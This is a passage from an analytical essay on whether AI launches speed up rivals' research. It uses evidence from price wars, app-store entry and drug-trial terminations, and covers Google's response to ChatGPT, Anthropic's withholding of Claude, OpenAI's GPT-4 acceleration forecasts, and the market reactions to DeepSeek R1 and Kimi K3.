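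The reactions also faded quickly. On average, a 1 per cent price cut by the attacker lowered the defender's price by a cumulative 0.5 per cent over the weeks until prices settled, but by only 0.01 per cent in the long run. A visible burst of competition can therefore have almost no lasting effect. This may not apply to AI, because price promotions, unlike data centres, are designed to be temporary.

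### App developers after Google and Apple launches

App stores let researchers see something closer to development work, because every update has a date. They also offer a comparison group. When Google launches a photo app, developers of entertainment apps have little reason to react, so they give an idea of what photo-app developers would have done without the launch. A method called difference-in-differences subtracts one group's change from the other's:

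effect = (photo apps after − photo apps before) − (entertainment apps after − entertainment apps before)

The answer is right only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the launch.

In *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, Foerderer, Kude and colleagues (2018) applied this method to Google Photos, which Google launched in May 2015 without announcing it beforehand. Using data on 6,620 apps, they estimated that the launch made major updates to photo apps 9.6 percentage points more likely. The paper says "per cent", but the 2016 working paper shows that the figure is in percentage points. This is a large increase, since only 1.8 per cent of the apps in the working paper's sample had a major update in an average month. The two groups had followed almost the same path in the three months before the launch.

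The working paper counted an update as major if its release notes contained words such as "new", "feature" or "major", so a small addition could qualify. It also followed the apps for only three months after the launch. The result is good evidence that developers released more updates, but much weaker evidence that they put more work into them.

Foerderer and colleagues think developers released more updates because of extra customer attention, not because they were racing Google. Photo apps received more reviews after the launch, but their average ratings did not fall, and apps whose ratings did fall were no more likely to be updated. Allowing for the extra reviews reduced one estimate of the launch's effect on updates from 7.1 to 4.5 percentage points. But updates can also prompt reviews, and a worried developer may update an app before its ratings fall, so the evidence for this explanation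 is weaker than the evidence that updates increased.

Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of Platform-Owner Entry and Complementor Responses*, found that most developers reacted in the opposite way when they had reason to expect a Google app. Between 2007 and 2015, Apple entered 31 app markets on its own phones. Google entered 84 per cent of the same markets, usually after Apple. When Apple released a flashlight feature, for example, developers of Android flashlight apps could guess that Google would follow. Wen and Zhu studied three such cases, comparing the threatened apps with apps from developers who faced no threat.

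Facing possible entry by Google, developers updated the threatened apps 5.1 per cent less and raised those apps' prices by 1.8 per cent. They updated their other apps 4 per cent more and released between 3 and 10 per cent more new ones. Developers with popular apps, by contrast, updated the threatened apps 7.8 per cent more and their other apps 15 per cent more. This resembles the patent-race models in which firms close to the leader compete harder and weaker ones move to areas with less competition. Like the disk drive makers that moved early, these developers began to respond before Google entered. An earlier version of the study (2016) found that they cut their work on the affected apps further once it had.

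Other app studies also disagree about the direction of the effect. *App Store Marketplace Competition* (2023) found that Apple's own apps encouraged other developers to innovate, while Google's took users away from them. *Sherlocking* (Leyden, 2026) compared 22 kinds of app that Apple entered between 2016 and 2021 with the same kinds of app on Google Play. About 22 per cent fewer new developers entered after Apple did, but the number leaving did not detectably change. Many of the 22 markets showed no effect.

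Apple and Google also run the stores where their competitors sell. Kapacinskaite (2024), in *Competing with the Platform*, points out that this gives a platform owner an authority that no ordinary competitor has. Most AI labs have no such authority over their rivals, so the app studies are an imperfect guide to how those rivals would react to a launch.

### Drug companies that learn of a rival's failure

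An app update is weak evidence of how much a firm spends on research. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) uses a more direct measure, which is when drug companies stop funding a project. It studies how they respond when a rival gives up on a drug, the reverse of a launch. This helps to separate two effects that a launch combines. A rival's failure leaves more customers for other firms, but it may also show that a scientific approach doesn't work.

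Krieger followed 10,639 projects between 1997 and 2014, each covering one drug for one disease. All had reached phase II trials, usually the first major test of whether a drug works. Krieger sorted rivals' failures by whether the failed drug treated the same disease, worked through the same biological mechanism, or both. The comparison group were projects for the same disease, at the same stage and age, that had not recently received news of a rival's failure.

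If a competitor's failed drug shared both the disease and the mechanism, a company became 109 per cent more likely to end its own project over the next six months. That raised the rate from the usual 1.2 per cent a quarter to roughly 2.5 per cent. If the failed drug used the same mechanism against another disease, the increase was 17 per cent. If it treated the same disease through a different mechanism, companies learned only that they had one competitor fewer, and on average they did not react. They became less likely to end their projects only in markets with few competitors.

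Drug companies can react directly to a competitor's failure. In spring 2018, Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of a similar drug and cited that failure. Bristol-Myers ended three trials of its own version, which it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition.

Drug trials suit this kind of study because companies register them publicly and usually announce when they stop. By phase II, the basic science is years old, so a new discovery is unlikely to affect several companies in the same month. Two similar drugs could still fail independently for the same reason, but Krieger's checks suggest this does not explain the results. Companies were also no more likely than usual to end projects in the months before a rival's announcement.

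Krieger's results suggest that a launch will affect rivals' research more through what it reveals about the technology than through the customers it takes. This extrapolates from failed trials to launches, and a company may be quicker to abandon a project after bad news than to start one after good news. The effect also depended on how much companies already knew. Companies in phase III, the last stage of trials, did not react to failures in phase II. A failure in another disease mattered much less when many other companies were still testing the same mechanism. By the same reasoning, a lab that has already trained a similar model should learn little from a rival's launch, and the first launch of its kind should matter more than later ones.

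The total effect was modest even though the reaction was strong, because only about a tenth of the projects ever received the most relevant kind of news. Krieger calculates that if companies had learned nothing from competitors, they would have run 3.7 per cent more quarters of phase II trials, at a cost of more than $2 billion.

It would be hard to copy this design for AI. One could compare a lab's spending on coding with its spending on video after a rival launches a coding model, if the lab disclosed both. But the lab might move chips from the video team to the coding team. The launch would then reduce spending on video, the comparison group, and the estimate would count the transfer twice, as a gain for coding and a loss for video. Wen and Zhu avoided this problem by taking their comparison apps from developers who had no threatened app, which is not possible in frontier AI.

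### Which launches draw a response

Firms respond more when a launch clearly threatens them. In the Dutch study, brands countered a price promotion more strongly if it came from a powerful brand or had cost them sales, but less strongly if the attacker was much more powerful than they were. *Launch Decisions and Competitive Reactions* (2002) found that competitors reacted more strongly when a launch seemed hostile or showed commitment, and faster when they expected it to affect them. Slow reactions may also have causes inside the responding company, so *Determinants of Competitors' Response Time to a New Product Introduction* (Bowman and Gatignon, 1995) examined the company's organization as well as the strategic pressure on it.

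Market growth has a less consistent effect. Steenkamp and colleagues note that Robinson found stronger retaliation against new consumer products in growing markets. In their own data, defenders in growing categories responded more strongly to promotions but less strongly to advertising. A launch by a leading AI lab that takes customers from an equally strong rival meets most of these conditions, so it would not be surprising if the rival quickly cut prices or released a product.

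Such a response does not show that the rival has increased its research spending, since it may only have moved people from other projects, as OpenAI did after Google launched Gemini 3. Looking only at the threatened product can also make a firm seem to be cutting back when it isn't. In Wen and Zhu's study, developers updated their threatened apps less but put more work into everything else.

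## ChatGPT in November 2022 and the response at Google and Microsoft

OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a modest release. On 30 November 2022 it put the chatbot on the web for free as a "research preview". OpenAI's launch post (2022) said the company wanted users' feedback on the system's strengths and weaknesses. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* (2022) quoted co-founder Sam Altman calling it an "early demo".

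ChatGPT was built on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which OpenAI had finished training in early 2022. OpenAI tuned the model for conversation with nearly the same method it had used for an earlier system, InstructGPT. Most people had never before had a free page where they could type a question and get an answer. A million people used ChatGPT within five days, according to The Economist's *The race of the AI labs heats up*. The drug companies in Krieger's study reacted mainly to news about whether a technology worked. Other labs learned little about that from ChatGPT, but they did learn how many people wanted a chatbot.

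### What Google already had

Google had announced its own conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 and let a small number of outsiders try it. DeepMind, a separately run company with the same parent, had recently shown Sparrow, a chatbot trained, like ChatGPT, with human feedback. In early 2023 The Economist, with help from a Google engineer, gave ChatGPT and Google's unreleased chatbot the same questions. Google's chatbot got five of ten competition maths problems right and ChatGPT got three. On ten reading questions from a school-leavers' exam, ChatGPT got nine right and Google's chatbot got seven. Twenty questions are too few to rank the two, and Google had two months to improve its chatbot after ChatGPT came out, but the scores make it unlikely that Google was far behind at the time of the launch. Yann LeCun of Meta told the magazine that no lab was more than two to six months ahead of the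 others.

Google's leaders were in no hurry to release any of this. Four weeks before the launch, its vice president of research, Zoubin Ghahramani, told the Associated Press that Google would not let people mass-produce text without controls, "not at this stage" (O'Brien, 2023, *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*). That same month, Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, told Time magazine, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things" (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). These remarks are valuable because neither man knew ChatGPT was coming.

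Google also had a commercial reason to wait, much like the disk drive makers in Igami's study. Advertising brought in more than 80 per cent of its revenue, and people who get a direct answer have less reason to click on an advertisement.

### The code red

Google's managers reacted quickly. A panel of senior executives that reviews new technology met less than two weeks after the launch, according to internal slides that The New York Times described in a report also carried by the Deccan Herald. In December the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had given up their daily roles in 2019, returned for several meetings and approved plans to add chatbot features to the search engine. Hemmadi (2022) noted in *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance* that employees raised concerns about ChatGPT at a company meeting in mid-December.

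On 21 December, The New York Times, which had obtained a memo and an audio recording, reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" (Grant and Metz). It also reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had upended the work of many groups, and that Google had reassigned teams from research, trust and safety, and other departments to develop and release AI products. The reassignments were to last until a company conference in May 2023.

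By January, Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products that year. It had probably begun many of them before ChatGPT appeared. The executives who met in December were already reviewing products for the May conference, including the third version of an app for trying out prototypes, and Google was also working on a second version of a code-writing tool. A company can hardly plan so many products in two weeks, so the launch probably affected Google's urgency more than which ones it developed. In the slides, Google also set a lower safety bar for most of these products than for the search chatbot, aiming to curb toxic output rather than prevent it. We can't tell whether Google had relaxed its standards without knowing what they were before the launch.

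In January 2023, Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, 6 per cent of its workforce, after a hiring spree during the pandemic. Google's AI push therefore relied at first on reassigning existing employees rather than hiring new ones.

According to a memo quoted in CNBC's *Google is asking employees to test potential ChatGPT competitors* (2023), Google's LaMDA team was to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT" over other projects in the short term, and some employees were to stop attending unrelated meetings. The team was working on "Apprentice Bard", the successor to an older internal chatbot that Google had discontinued. Testers noticed its answers improving within weeks, which was technical progress, but on a product built around an existing model.

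Google announced Bard in February 2023. Some employees called the announcement "rushed" and "botched" (Fortune, 2023). The public could first use Bard in March, less than four months after ChatGPT's launch.

The largest change came in April, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its in-house AI team, and put Hassabis in charge. Google had kept DeepMind separate since buying it in 2014. Patel, in *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*, linked the merger to ChatGPT's popularity and to a renewed threat from Microsoft in search. Fortune (2026) also says that the rise of ChatGPT and other competitors prompted it.

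DeepMind had been moving towards language models well before ChatGPT, as Irving told Cottier. Before the merger, its researchers told The Economist that the lab was shifting more resources to language models. But for years it had also pursued problems such as protein folding, which contributed little to Google's profits. After the merger, the combined unit concentrated "almost squarely" on general-purpose models that could keep pace with OpenAI's and Microsoft's, according to *Google, the sleeping giant in global AI race, now ‘fully awake’* (Bergen and Purnell, 2025).

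### Microsoft's investment

Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which had trained GPT-3.5 on Microsoft's computers. In January 2023 the two companies announced that they were extending their partnership, and The Economist put Microsoft's new investment at $10 billion.

The deal came less than two months after ChatGPT's launch, but The Wall Street Journal had reported in October 2022 that Microsoft was in advanced talks to put more money into OpenAI, so ChatGPT can't have started those talks. Its success may have raised the amount or sped up the signing, but the terms discussed in October were not public, so they can't be compared with the final deal. The money also increased capability investment at OpenAI itself, so the deal would count as a response by competitors only if they then spent more to keep up.

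In February 2023, Microsoft opened a preview of a new version of its search engine, Bing, with an OpenAI chatbot. OpenAI had finished training a stronger model, GPT-4, before it launched ChatGPT, so Google would probably have faced a chatbot in a rival search engine during 2023 even if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. It is less clear how much of a threat Google would have considered it. Dexter Thillien, an analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit, told O'Brien that ChatGPT's answers were too inaccurate, outdated and expensive to produce to endanger Google's search business.

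### What share prices can show

If investors had expected ChatGPT to hurt Google, Alphabet's shares should have fallen on the news. Terada (2025) tested this in *Do OpenAI's Activities Affect Big Tech?* with an event study of Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Terada estimated each company's abnormal return, as MacKinlay defines it, over short periods around OpenAI's product launches, Microsoft's investments in OpenAI, and agreements to build OpenAI's technology into other products.

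ChatGPT's release had no statistically significant effect on the share price of any of the five companies. Microsoft's investments in OpenAI had no significant effect on its own share price either. Microsoft's shares did rise significantly when it added OpenAI's technology to Bing and its Edge browser, as did Apple's when it added the technology to the iPhone's software. Terada concludes that OpenAI complements the big technology companies more than it competes with them.

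That conclusion is too strong for the release itself, because a test on one company at a time can miss even a large effect. Suppose a company's shares typically move by 1.5 per cent a day for reasons unrelated to the market. A one-day abnormal return must then reach about 3 per cent to be statistically significant. For a company worth $1.3 trillion, roughly Alphabet's value at the time, that is nearly $40 billion. If Alphabet had decided that day to spend an extra $2 billion on research, and investors had thought every dollar wasted, its shares should have fallen by only 0.15 per cent.

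A share price also combines effects that can cancel out. If investors expected Google to lose some search traffic and spend more on research, but also to earn more from selling AI services, they might value the company as before. So the price could stay flat even if Google greatly increased its research. A sharp fall would not have proved that research was increasing, since investors might only have expected Google to lose customers.

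Timing is another difficulty, because few investors can have known on 30 November that ChatGPT would reach a million users in five days or that Google would declare an emergency. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) found that some effects of the release took several weeks to show up in prices. It compares companies by how much of their employees' work ChatGPT could help with or replace, so it measures the expected gains and losses from using AI, not whether AI labs invested more in building it.

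Share prices responded more clearly in Taiwan. *OpenAI's technological announcements* (Chou, Chen and Lin) reports that shares investors associate with AI outperformed those of similar companies after OpenAI's announcements, and by more over longer periods. If many of those companies supply chips and servers, investors may have expected demand for hardware to rise. But the study pools several announcements, and it is impossible to tell from suppliers' share prices alone which lab is expanding or whether it would have expanded anyway.

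### What would have happened without the launch

In October 2025, Pichai said that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" (NDTV, *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*). He added that the chatbot still had a lot of issues in late 2022 and that releasing it then would have been risky. Hassabis has similarly said that labs had capabilities like ChatGPT's before OpenAI released it (Crouse, 2025, *Google's Hassabis*).

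Much of the other evidence also favours a small effect. Anthropic had built a similar assistant, Claude, and was withholding it. Character AI had a competing chatbot, and OpenAI was preparing GPT-4. With so many comparable systems, someone would probably have shown soon that millions of people wanted one, even without ChatGPT.

Google's behaviour before the launch is evidence for a large effect. It had owned a capable chatbot for more than a year and had chosen not to release it widely, for reasons that would still have applied in 2023. Pichai made his estimate three years later, when he had an interest in portraying Google as nearly ready. The remarks from November 2022 are better evidence of what Google intended, and they don't mention a launch within months. Hassabis also seems to have wanted a different course. In the interview *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind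 CEO*, Abram quoted his earlier statement that, if he had had his way, he would have left AI "in the lab for longer" and done more projects like AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding system.

Bergen and Purnell report that Google later avoided a break-up in an American monopoly case partly because of the perceived threat from AI newcomers. This supports the view that chatbots compete with search, but it provides little evidence of how much research Google did in response.

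The four tests give different results for different parts of the response:

| Response | Planned before the launch? | Dated change | Enough time for the launch to cause it? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google moves staff to AI products | No sign of it | December 2022 to January 2023 | Yes | At first, only until May 2023 |
| Google opens Bard | A chatbot existed, with no known release date | March 2023 | Yes, because the model was ready | No, if Google would have released one later |
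| Google merges its AI labs | No sign of it | April 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft invests in OpenAI | Yes, talks were under way by October | January 2023 | Only to change the size or timing | Yes, but much of it was probably coming anyway |

Bard is the clearest case of a launch that ChatGPT brought forward, though it is uncertain by how much. If Pichai's "few months" ran from November 2022, Google would have launched a chatbot at about the time it opened Bard anyway, and ChatGPT barely changed the date. If Google would otherwise have waited for its May conference, ChatGPT brought the launch forward by about two months. If Google would have stayed as cautious as it was in November 2022 until the end of 2023, the difference was about nine months. Such a long wait seems unlikely with Bing and GPT-4 arriving in the spring, so ChatGPT most plausibly brought the launch forward by a few months.

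Bard did not advance the frontier, because Google built it on a model it already had, at a time when OpenAI held a better one. GPT-4 was not an effect of ChatGPT either, since OpenAI had finished training it before ChatGPT launched. If ChatGPT sped up frontier research at Google, it did so mainly through the merger and through Gemini, the family of models that Pichai says Google "kickstarted" afterwards. Google released the first Gemini models in December 2023. Gemini 3 reached the top of closely watched rankings in late 2025, but Google also drew on its profits, data and in-house chips, all of which it had before ChatGPT.

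A simple calculation helps to compare the two views. Suppose the reorganization made Google's research s times as fast, and that without ChatGPT some other event would have prompted the same reorganization T months later. Google would have spent those T months on work that takes only T/s months at the faster pace. ChatGPT therefore brought every later milestone at Google forward by

T − T/s = T(1 − 1/s).

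Two estimates assume, only for illustration, that the reorganization made Google's research 25 per cent faster. If GPT-4's launch in March 2023 would have had the same effect on Google, T is 3.5 months and the gain is 0.7 months, or about three weeks. If Google would have waited a full year, the gain is 2.4 months, or about ten weeks. The first result falls within Christiano's range of one to four weeks and the second within his commenter's range of 8 to 16. Their guesses were about AI as a whole and this formula covers only Google, but the results show how two people could agree on how strongly Google reacted and still disagree about the lasting effect. The estimate also depends heavily on s. If the merger doubled the pace of research, even the shorter wait gives a gain of seven weeks. If the disruption of merging two labs, or the loss of DeepMind's scientific projects, slowed Google's research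 overall, the gain would be negative.

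## Two attempts to limit the effect: Claude in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it had already finished training GPT-4, and Anthropic was holding back a capable chatbot of its own. Both companies later said they had waited partly because they feared a race.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | Finishes training Claude and decides not to release it | Finishes training GPT-4 |
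| November 2022 | Is still testing Claude | Launches ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | Launches Claude | Launches GPT-4 |

### Why Anthropic held Claude back

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in early 2021, and by the summer of 2022 it had about 50 staff. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for Time, reports that the company's new chatbot was far more powerful than anything its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had seen. Amodei knew that releasing it could make Anthropic rich and famous, but he feared setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems, so the company kept testing it internally. ChatGPT appeared about three months later. Amodei told Perrigo he suspected that holding the chatbot back was "the right thing to do", but said it was "not totally clear-cut".

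Amodei gave much the same account on a podcast in February 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). He said Anthropic had worried that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Once another company had launched, he saw no reason to keep waiting. NDTV quotes him as saying that "probably the world gained a few months" from the delay.

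Amodei called the decision "very commercially expensive" and said that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI because of it. Perrigo puts the likely cost in the billions of dollars. These estimates assume that Claude would have become as popular as ChatGPT did and that a company of 50 people could have served millions of users.

Amodei gave both accounts after ChatGPT's success, when having held Claude back was good for Anthropic's reputation. So they are weaker evidence of what he expected in 2022 than a memo from that summer would be.

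### How much time the delay gained

Withholding Claude probably delayed the rush into chatbots by about three months at most, because ChatGPT's release then started it. Anthropic's further wait until March 2023 can't have delayed it much more, since competitors were already reacting to ChatGPT.

Postponing the race by three months would delay a lab's later milestones by only 0.6 months, or about two and a half weeks. This estimate uses the formula applied to Google earlier and again assumes that research is 25 per cent faster after the shock. Amodei's "few months" is therefore plausible as extra time before the race began, but not as a delay in the arrival of more advanced AI.

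Even the smaller figure is based on the assumption that Claude would have had as much effect as ChatGPT. Few people had heard of Anthropic, and it might have sold access to businesses instead of offering Claude free online. But OpenAI already had the model behind ChatGPT and could have responded to a successful launch within weeks, so the public might soon have had two chatbots to compare.

Amodei compared his choice to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had stayed silent. A lab that waits alone bears all the disadvantages of waiting, and the benefit lasts only until the first competitor launches. Suppose each competitor with a chatbot has a launch rate of 0.1 a month. The expected wait until the first launch is then ten months with one competitor, 3.3 months with three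 and two months with five. In autumn 2022 OpenAI, Google and Character AI all had chatbots, so Anthropic could not have expected its restraint to gain much time.

Some people doubt that withholding Claude hid much from OpenAI. One participant in an online forum discussion gave about a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because somebody there saw or heard about an impressive demonstration of Claude, but named no witness or document. Amodei said on the podcast that "a couple of other companies could see the power of the models", but he may have meant their own models.

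If the guess is right, Anthropic sped OpenAI up by building Claude and letting people see it, though launching it would have sped OpenAI up more. Another participant made this point by ranking a lab's options from the one that speeds up AI least to the one that speeds it up most: building nothing, building a model in complete secrecy, letting competitors learn of it, publicizing it with demonstrations, and releasing it to customers. Anthropic avoided the last two in 2022. How much that helped depends on how much OpenAI had already learned, and there is no good evidence on that.

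### The delay as a costly signal

Holding a product back could also slow a race by showing competitors that the company is careful, since a lab that expects others to be careful has less reason to hurry. But any company can claim to be careful, so competitors should pay more attention to actions that a careless company would find too expensive.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), which distinguishes four kinds of costly signal. A company can tie its hands with a public commitment, spend money up front that it can't recover, take on costs that fall due later (instalment costs), or make an up-front investment that may pay for itself. *Decoding Intentions* treats the delay of Claude as an instalment cost, presumably because Anthropic kept losing business while it waited. It interprets the delay as a sign that Anthropic wanted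 to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to cause. Helen Toner, a co-author, sat on OpenAI's board at the time.

This reading credits Anthropic for giving up money it may not have expected to make. Nobody knew in the summer of 2022 how popular a chatbot would be. According to reporting that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, a tenth of the number who used it in the first five days. If Amodei's expectations were similar, he would have expected the decision to cost Anthropic much less than billions of dollars.

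The delay also could not have reassured competitors in 2022 unless they knew about it. It became useful as a signal later, mostly to other audiences. Perrigo reports that many people in AI safety took it as evidence that Anthropic put safety ahead of money, which gave Amodei more credibility than others who issued similar warnings. That may have helped Anthropic recruit staff and influence regulation, but neither would have slowed OpenAI or Google in autumn 2022.

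### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind?

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, which by some measures was the most capable AI system then available to the public. This surprised many people who followed the company, because they believed it had promised not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities.

Much of the evidence for such a promise is second-hand. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* recalled an employee saying, roughly, that the company wanted to be "near the front of the pack" so that its safety research stayed relevant, but not at the very front, where it would make the race worse. Critics have since claimed that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the same impression. Another forum participant remembered Anthropic people talking in 2022 about being careful with releases, but thought it had always been clear that these were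 general thoughts about strategy, not commitments.

Anthropic's written statements were looser than the promise people remembered. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company wrote that it might prefer slower progress but had to prepare for the outcomes it expected. In its later Responsible Scaling Policy, it pledged to withhold models above certain levels of capability until it had strong enough safety measures, but a lab can keep that pledge and still release the best model in the world. On this evidence, Anthropic probably let people form an expectation that it later disappointed, but the case that it broke a definite promise is weak.

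People also disagreed about what counted as the frontier. The commenter who reported the employee's remark noticed that even the first Claude seemed better than any public model, and wondered whether Anthropic was comparing it with unreleased models. By that standard, the first Claude did not advance the frontier, because GPT-4 already existed. But competitors can react only to models they know about, so the comparison with released models matters more for Claude's effect on other labs.

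Staying just behind the leader might not have slowed the race. In the patent-race model by Fudenberg and colleagues, a leader sometimes moves fast when a follower is one step behind and more slowly when the follower is further back. A strong second-best model would also take customers from the leader. The policy would mainly have kept Anthropic from being the first to show that some new ability was possible.

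In *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* (2025), an interview transcript, Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, says the company at first expected to have to choose between safety and competitiveness, but came to think that each helped the other. His example is Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model in the Claude 3 family, with which "we were finally at the frontier". Users liked its personality, which Mann credits to the company's alignment research. If safety work makes a model more popular, it also makes the model a greater threat to competitors, who may speed up in response.

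### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

Before launching GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI tried to predict how much the launch would speed up others. The *GPT-4 System Card*, a document on the model's risks and what OpenAI had done about them, describes this exercise. It defines "acceleration risk" as the risk that racing leads to lower safety standards, the spread of bad norms and faster AI timelines. Only faster timelines count as a speed-up in the sense used here, because a launch could lead competitors to skip safety tests without leading them to train any extra models.

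OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions. It asked them how changing the timing of the launch, its publicity and how GPT-4 was commercialized would affect concrete indicators of acceleration risk. They predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including waiting a further six months and publicizing GPT-4 less than OpenAI had publicized GPT-3.

OpenAI did not wait the extra six months, and it does not explain why in the card. It writes that it had learned from recent launches that a quiet approach to publicity can have limited effect, especially when a product offers new abilities that are easy to use. It does not name ChatGPT, but the description fits. ChatGPT's launch was so quiet that, according to the reporting Willison quoted, many OpenAI employees did not notice it, including some who worked on safety. OpenAI still could not stop users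 from sharing what they made with it.

The published results are not detailed enough to show how much a different launch would have helped. OpenAI does not report how many forecasters took part, how large an effect they expected, how much they disagreed or what the indicators were. It also asked them about commercial method but does not report what they predicted. A predicted fall of either 1 per cent or 50 per cent would fit its summary, and nobody outside the company can check whether the forecasters were right.

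The measured effect of the six-month delay depends heavily on the indicator. Suppose the indicator was how much competitors would spend on training by the end of 2023. A launch in mid-March gives them nine and a half months to respond, while a launch in mid-September gives them three and a half. The delay would reduce spending by that date even if competitors later did everything they would have done anyway. Spending in 2025 would be a better measure of a lasting effect, but it is much harder to forecast.

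The date of the forecasts also matters. Before ChatGPT, the forecasters could reasonably have expected a six-month delay to keep the field calm for six months. By March 2023, Google was already responding to ChatGPT, so a delay could only have postponed a second shock. The card gives no date for the forecasts, but it compares the publicity with GPT-3's rather than ChatGPT's, which is weak evidence that OpenAI wrote the questions before November 2022.

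### Six months or eight?

OpenAI says in the card that acceleration risk was one reason why it spent months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch. Versions of the card differ on how many. The first appeared in March 2023 inside OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) and gave the figure as eight months. The current version gives six, with a new footnote saying that some safety work, such as testing earlier versions of the model, began even sooner. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, a little over seven months before the launch if one counts from the start of the month, so neither figure quite matches the calendar. ("Finished training" probably refers to the first and most expensive stage, in which the model learns to predict text, because the company went on adjusting the model afterwards.)

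The more important uncertainty is how much of this time OpenAI added because of acceleration risk. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts probe the model for dangers and used their findings to retrain it. That work would have taken some months even if OpenAI had not worried about speeding up competitors. The added delay could have been several weeks, or nothing.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT during the same period, and the alarm this caused at Google outweighed any calming effect of an otherwise quiet autumn. In a related criticism, *Decoding Intentions* judges that researchers who wanted to understand GPT-4's risks welcomed the system card, but that it did less to convince people of OpenAI's commitment to safety because ChatGPT had overshadowed it.

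### What competitors could learn from GPT-4

OpenAI also tried to limit what others could copy. Citing competition and safety, it left GPT-4's size, hardware, training data and training method out of the technical report.

But the report did contain good evidence that building one was worth the money. GPT-4 scored in the top tenth of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom tenth. On a broad test of academic and professional knowledge it got 86.4 per cent, compared with 75.2 per cent for the best earlier system from another developer. OpenAI had also predicted part of this performance in advance. It fitted the formula

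L(C) = aC^b + c

to small models, where C is the computing power used in training, L is the model's error in predicting text, and a, b and c are constants. None of the small models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, yet the formula predicted GPT-4's final error accurately.

This is useful to a competitor deciding whether to pay for a very large training run. As in Loury's race, it must commit most of the money before it knows the result, but OpenAI had shown that a lab can predict some of the result from cheap experiments. Other labs had used similar formulas before, so the main news was how well the method worked at such a scale. Labs learned from ChatGPT that customers wanted chatbots, and from GPT-4 that much better ones were possible. If Krieger's results for drug companies also apply to AI labs, GPT-4 should have had the larger effect on research, even though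 ChatGPT caused more visible alarm. OpenAI hid most of this news from competitors by keeping GPT-4 private from August to March, which is probably the best argument that the wait slowed anyone down.

OpenAI also concluded that GPT-4 was most likely to affect international stability by increasing demand for competing products in other countries. A longer wait would have postponed that demand, but ChatGPT had already created some of it. The company listed other conditions that could speed up AI development abroad, including government innovation policies, existing export-control agreements and the know-how scientists share. A lab can't change most of these by choosing a different launch date.

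OpenAI called its forecasting approach experimental and said it was working on more reliable estimates. It does not appear to have repeated the exercise in later system cards. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), for example, reports that OpenAI found no significant increase in safety risk compared with existing models. That finding concerns the model's capabilities and does not address how other labs would respond to the launch.

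## DeepSeek R1 in 2025 and Kimi K3 in 2026

GPT-4 gave competitors evidence that a very large training run was worth paying for. Two later launches by Chinese labs made investors wonder whether American companies were spending too much. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Both models came close to the best available at the time. R1 was an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download the trained model and run it on their own computers. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights later in July.

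### What competitors learned

R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematical and scientific reasoning, at a much lower price. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek also reported spending only about $5.6 million on computing power to train the underlying model, excluding earlier research and experiments. Taboga, who compares the two launches in detail, contrasts this with an estimated $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 and notes that later analyses cast doubt on DeepSeek's figures.

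DeepSeek had published the $5.6 million figure in December 2024, in a technical report on the underlying model, so a competitor that followed its work could have known the figure more than three weeks before R1 came out. R1 then showed that a model built on this cheap base could reason as well as o1, and it drew a great deal of publicity.

Competitors learned less about cost from K3 than from R1. Moonshot AI conceded in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that K3 trailed the strongest closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The company claimed to use computing power about 2.5 times as efficiently as it had with K2, but Taboga points out that the launch included no claim of cheap training like DeepSeek's. K3's price per token was half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 used about twice as many tokens as a typical model. Running a standard set of tests cost $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol and only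 $640 with Grok 4.5, a slightly weaker American model. K3 mainly showed that one more company could build a model of this quality and sell it at roughly the existing price.

### How share prices moved

Taboga measured price changes from the close on the first day of each period to the close on the last.

| Change in price (per cent) | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
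| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0 | −3.1 |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1 | −5.8 |
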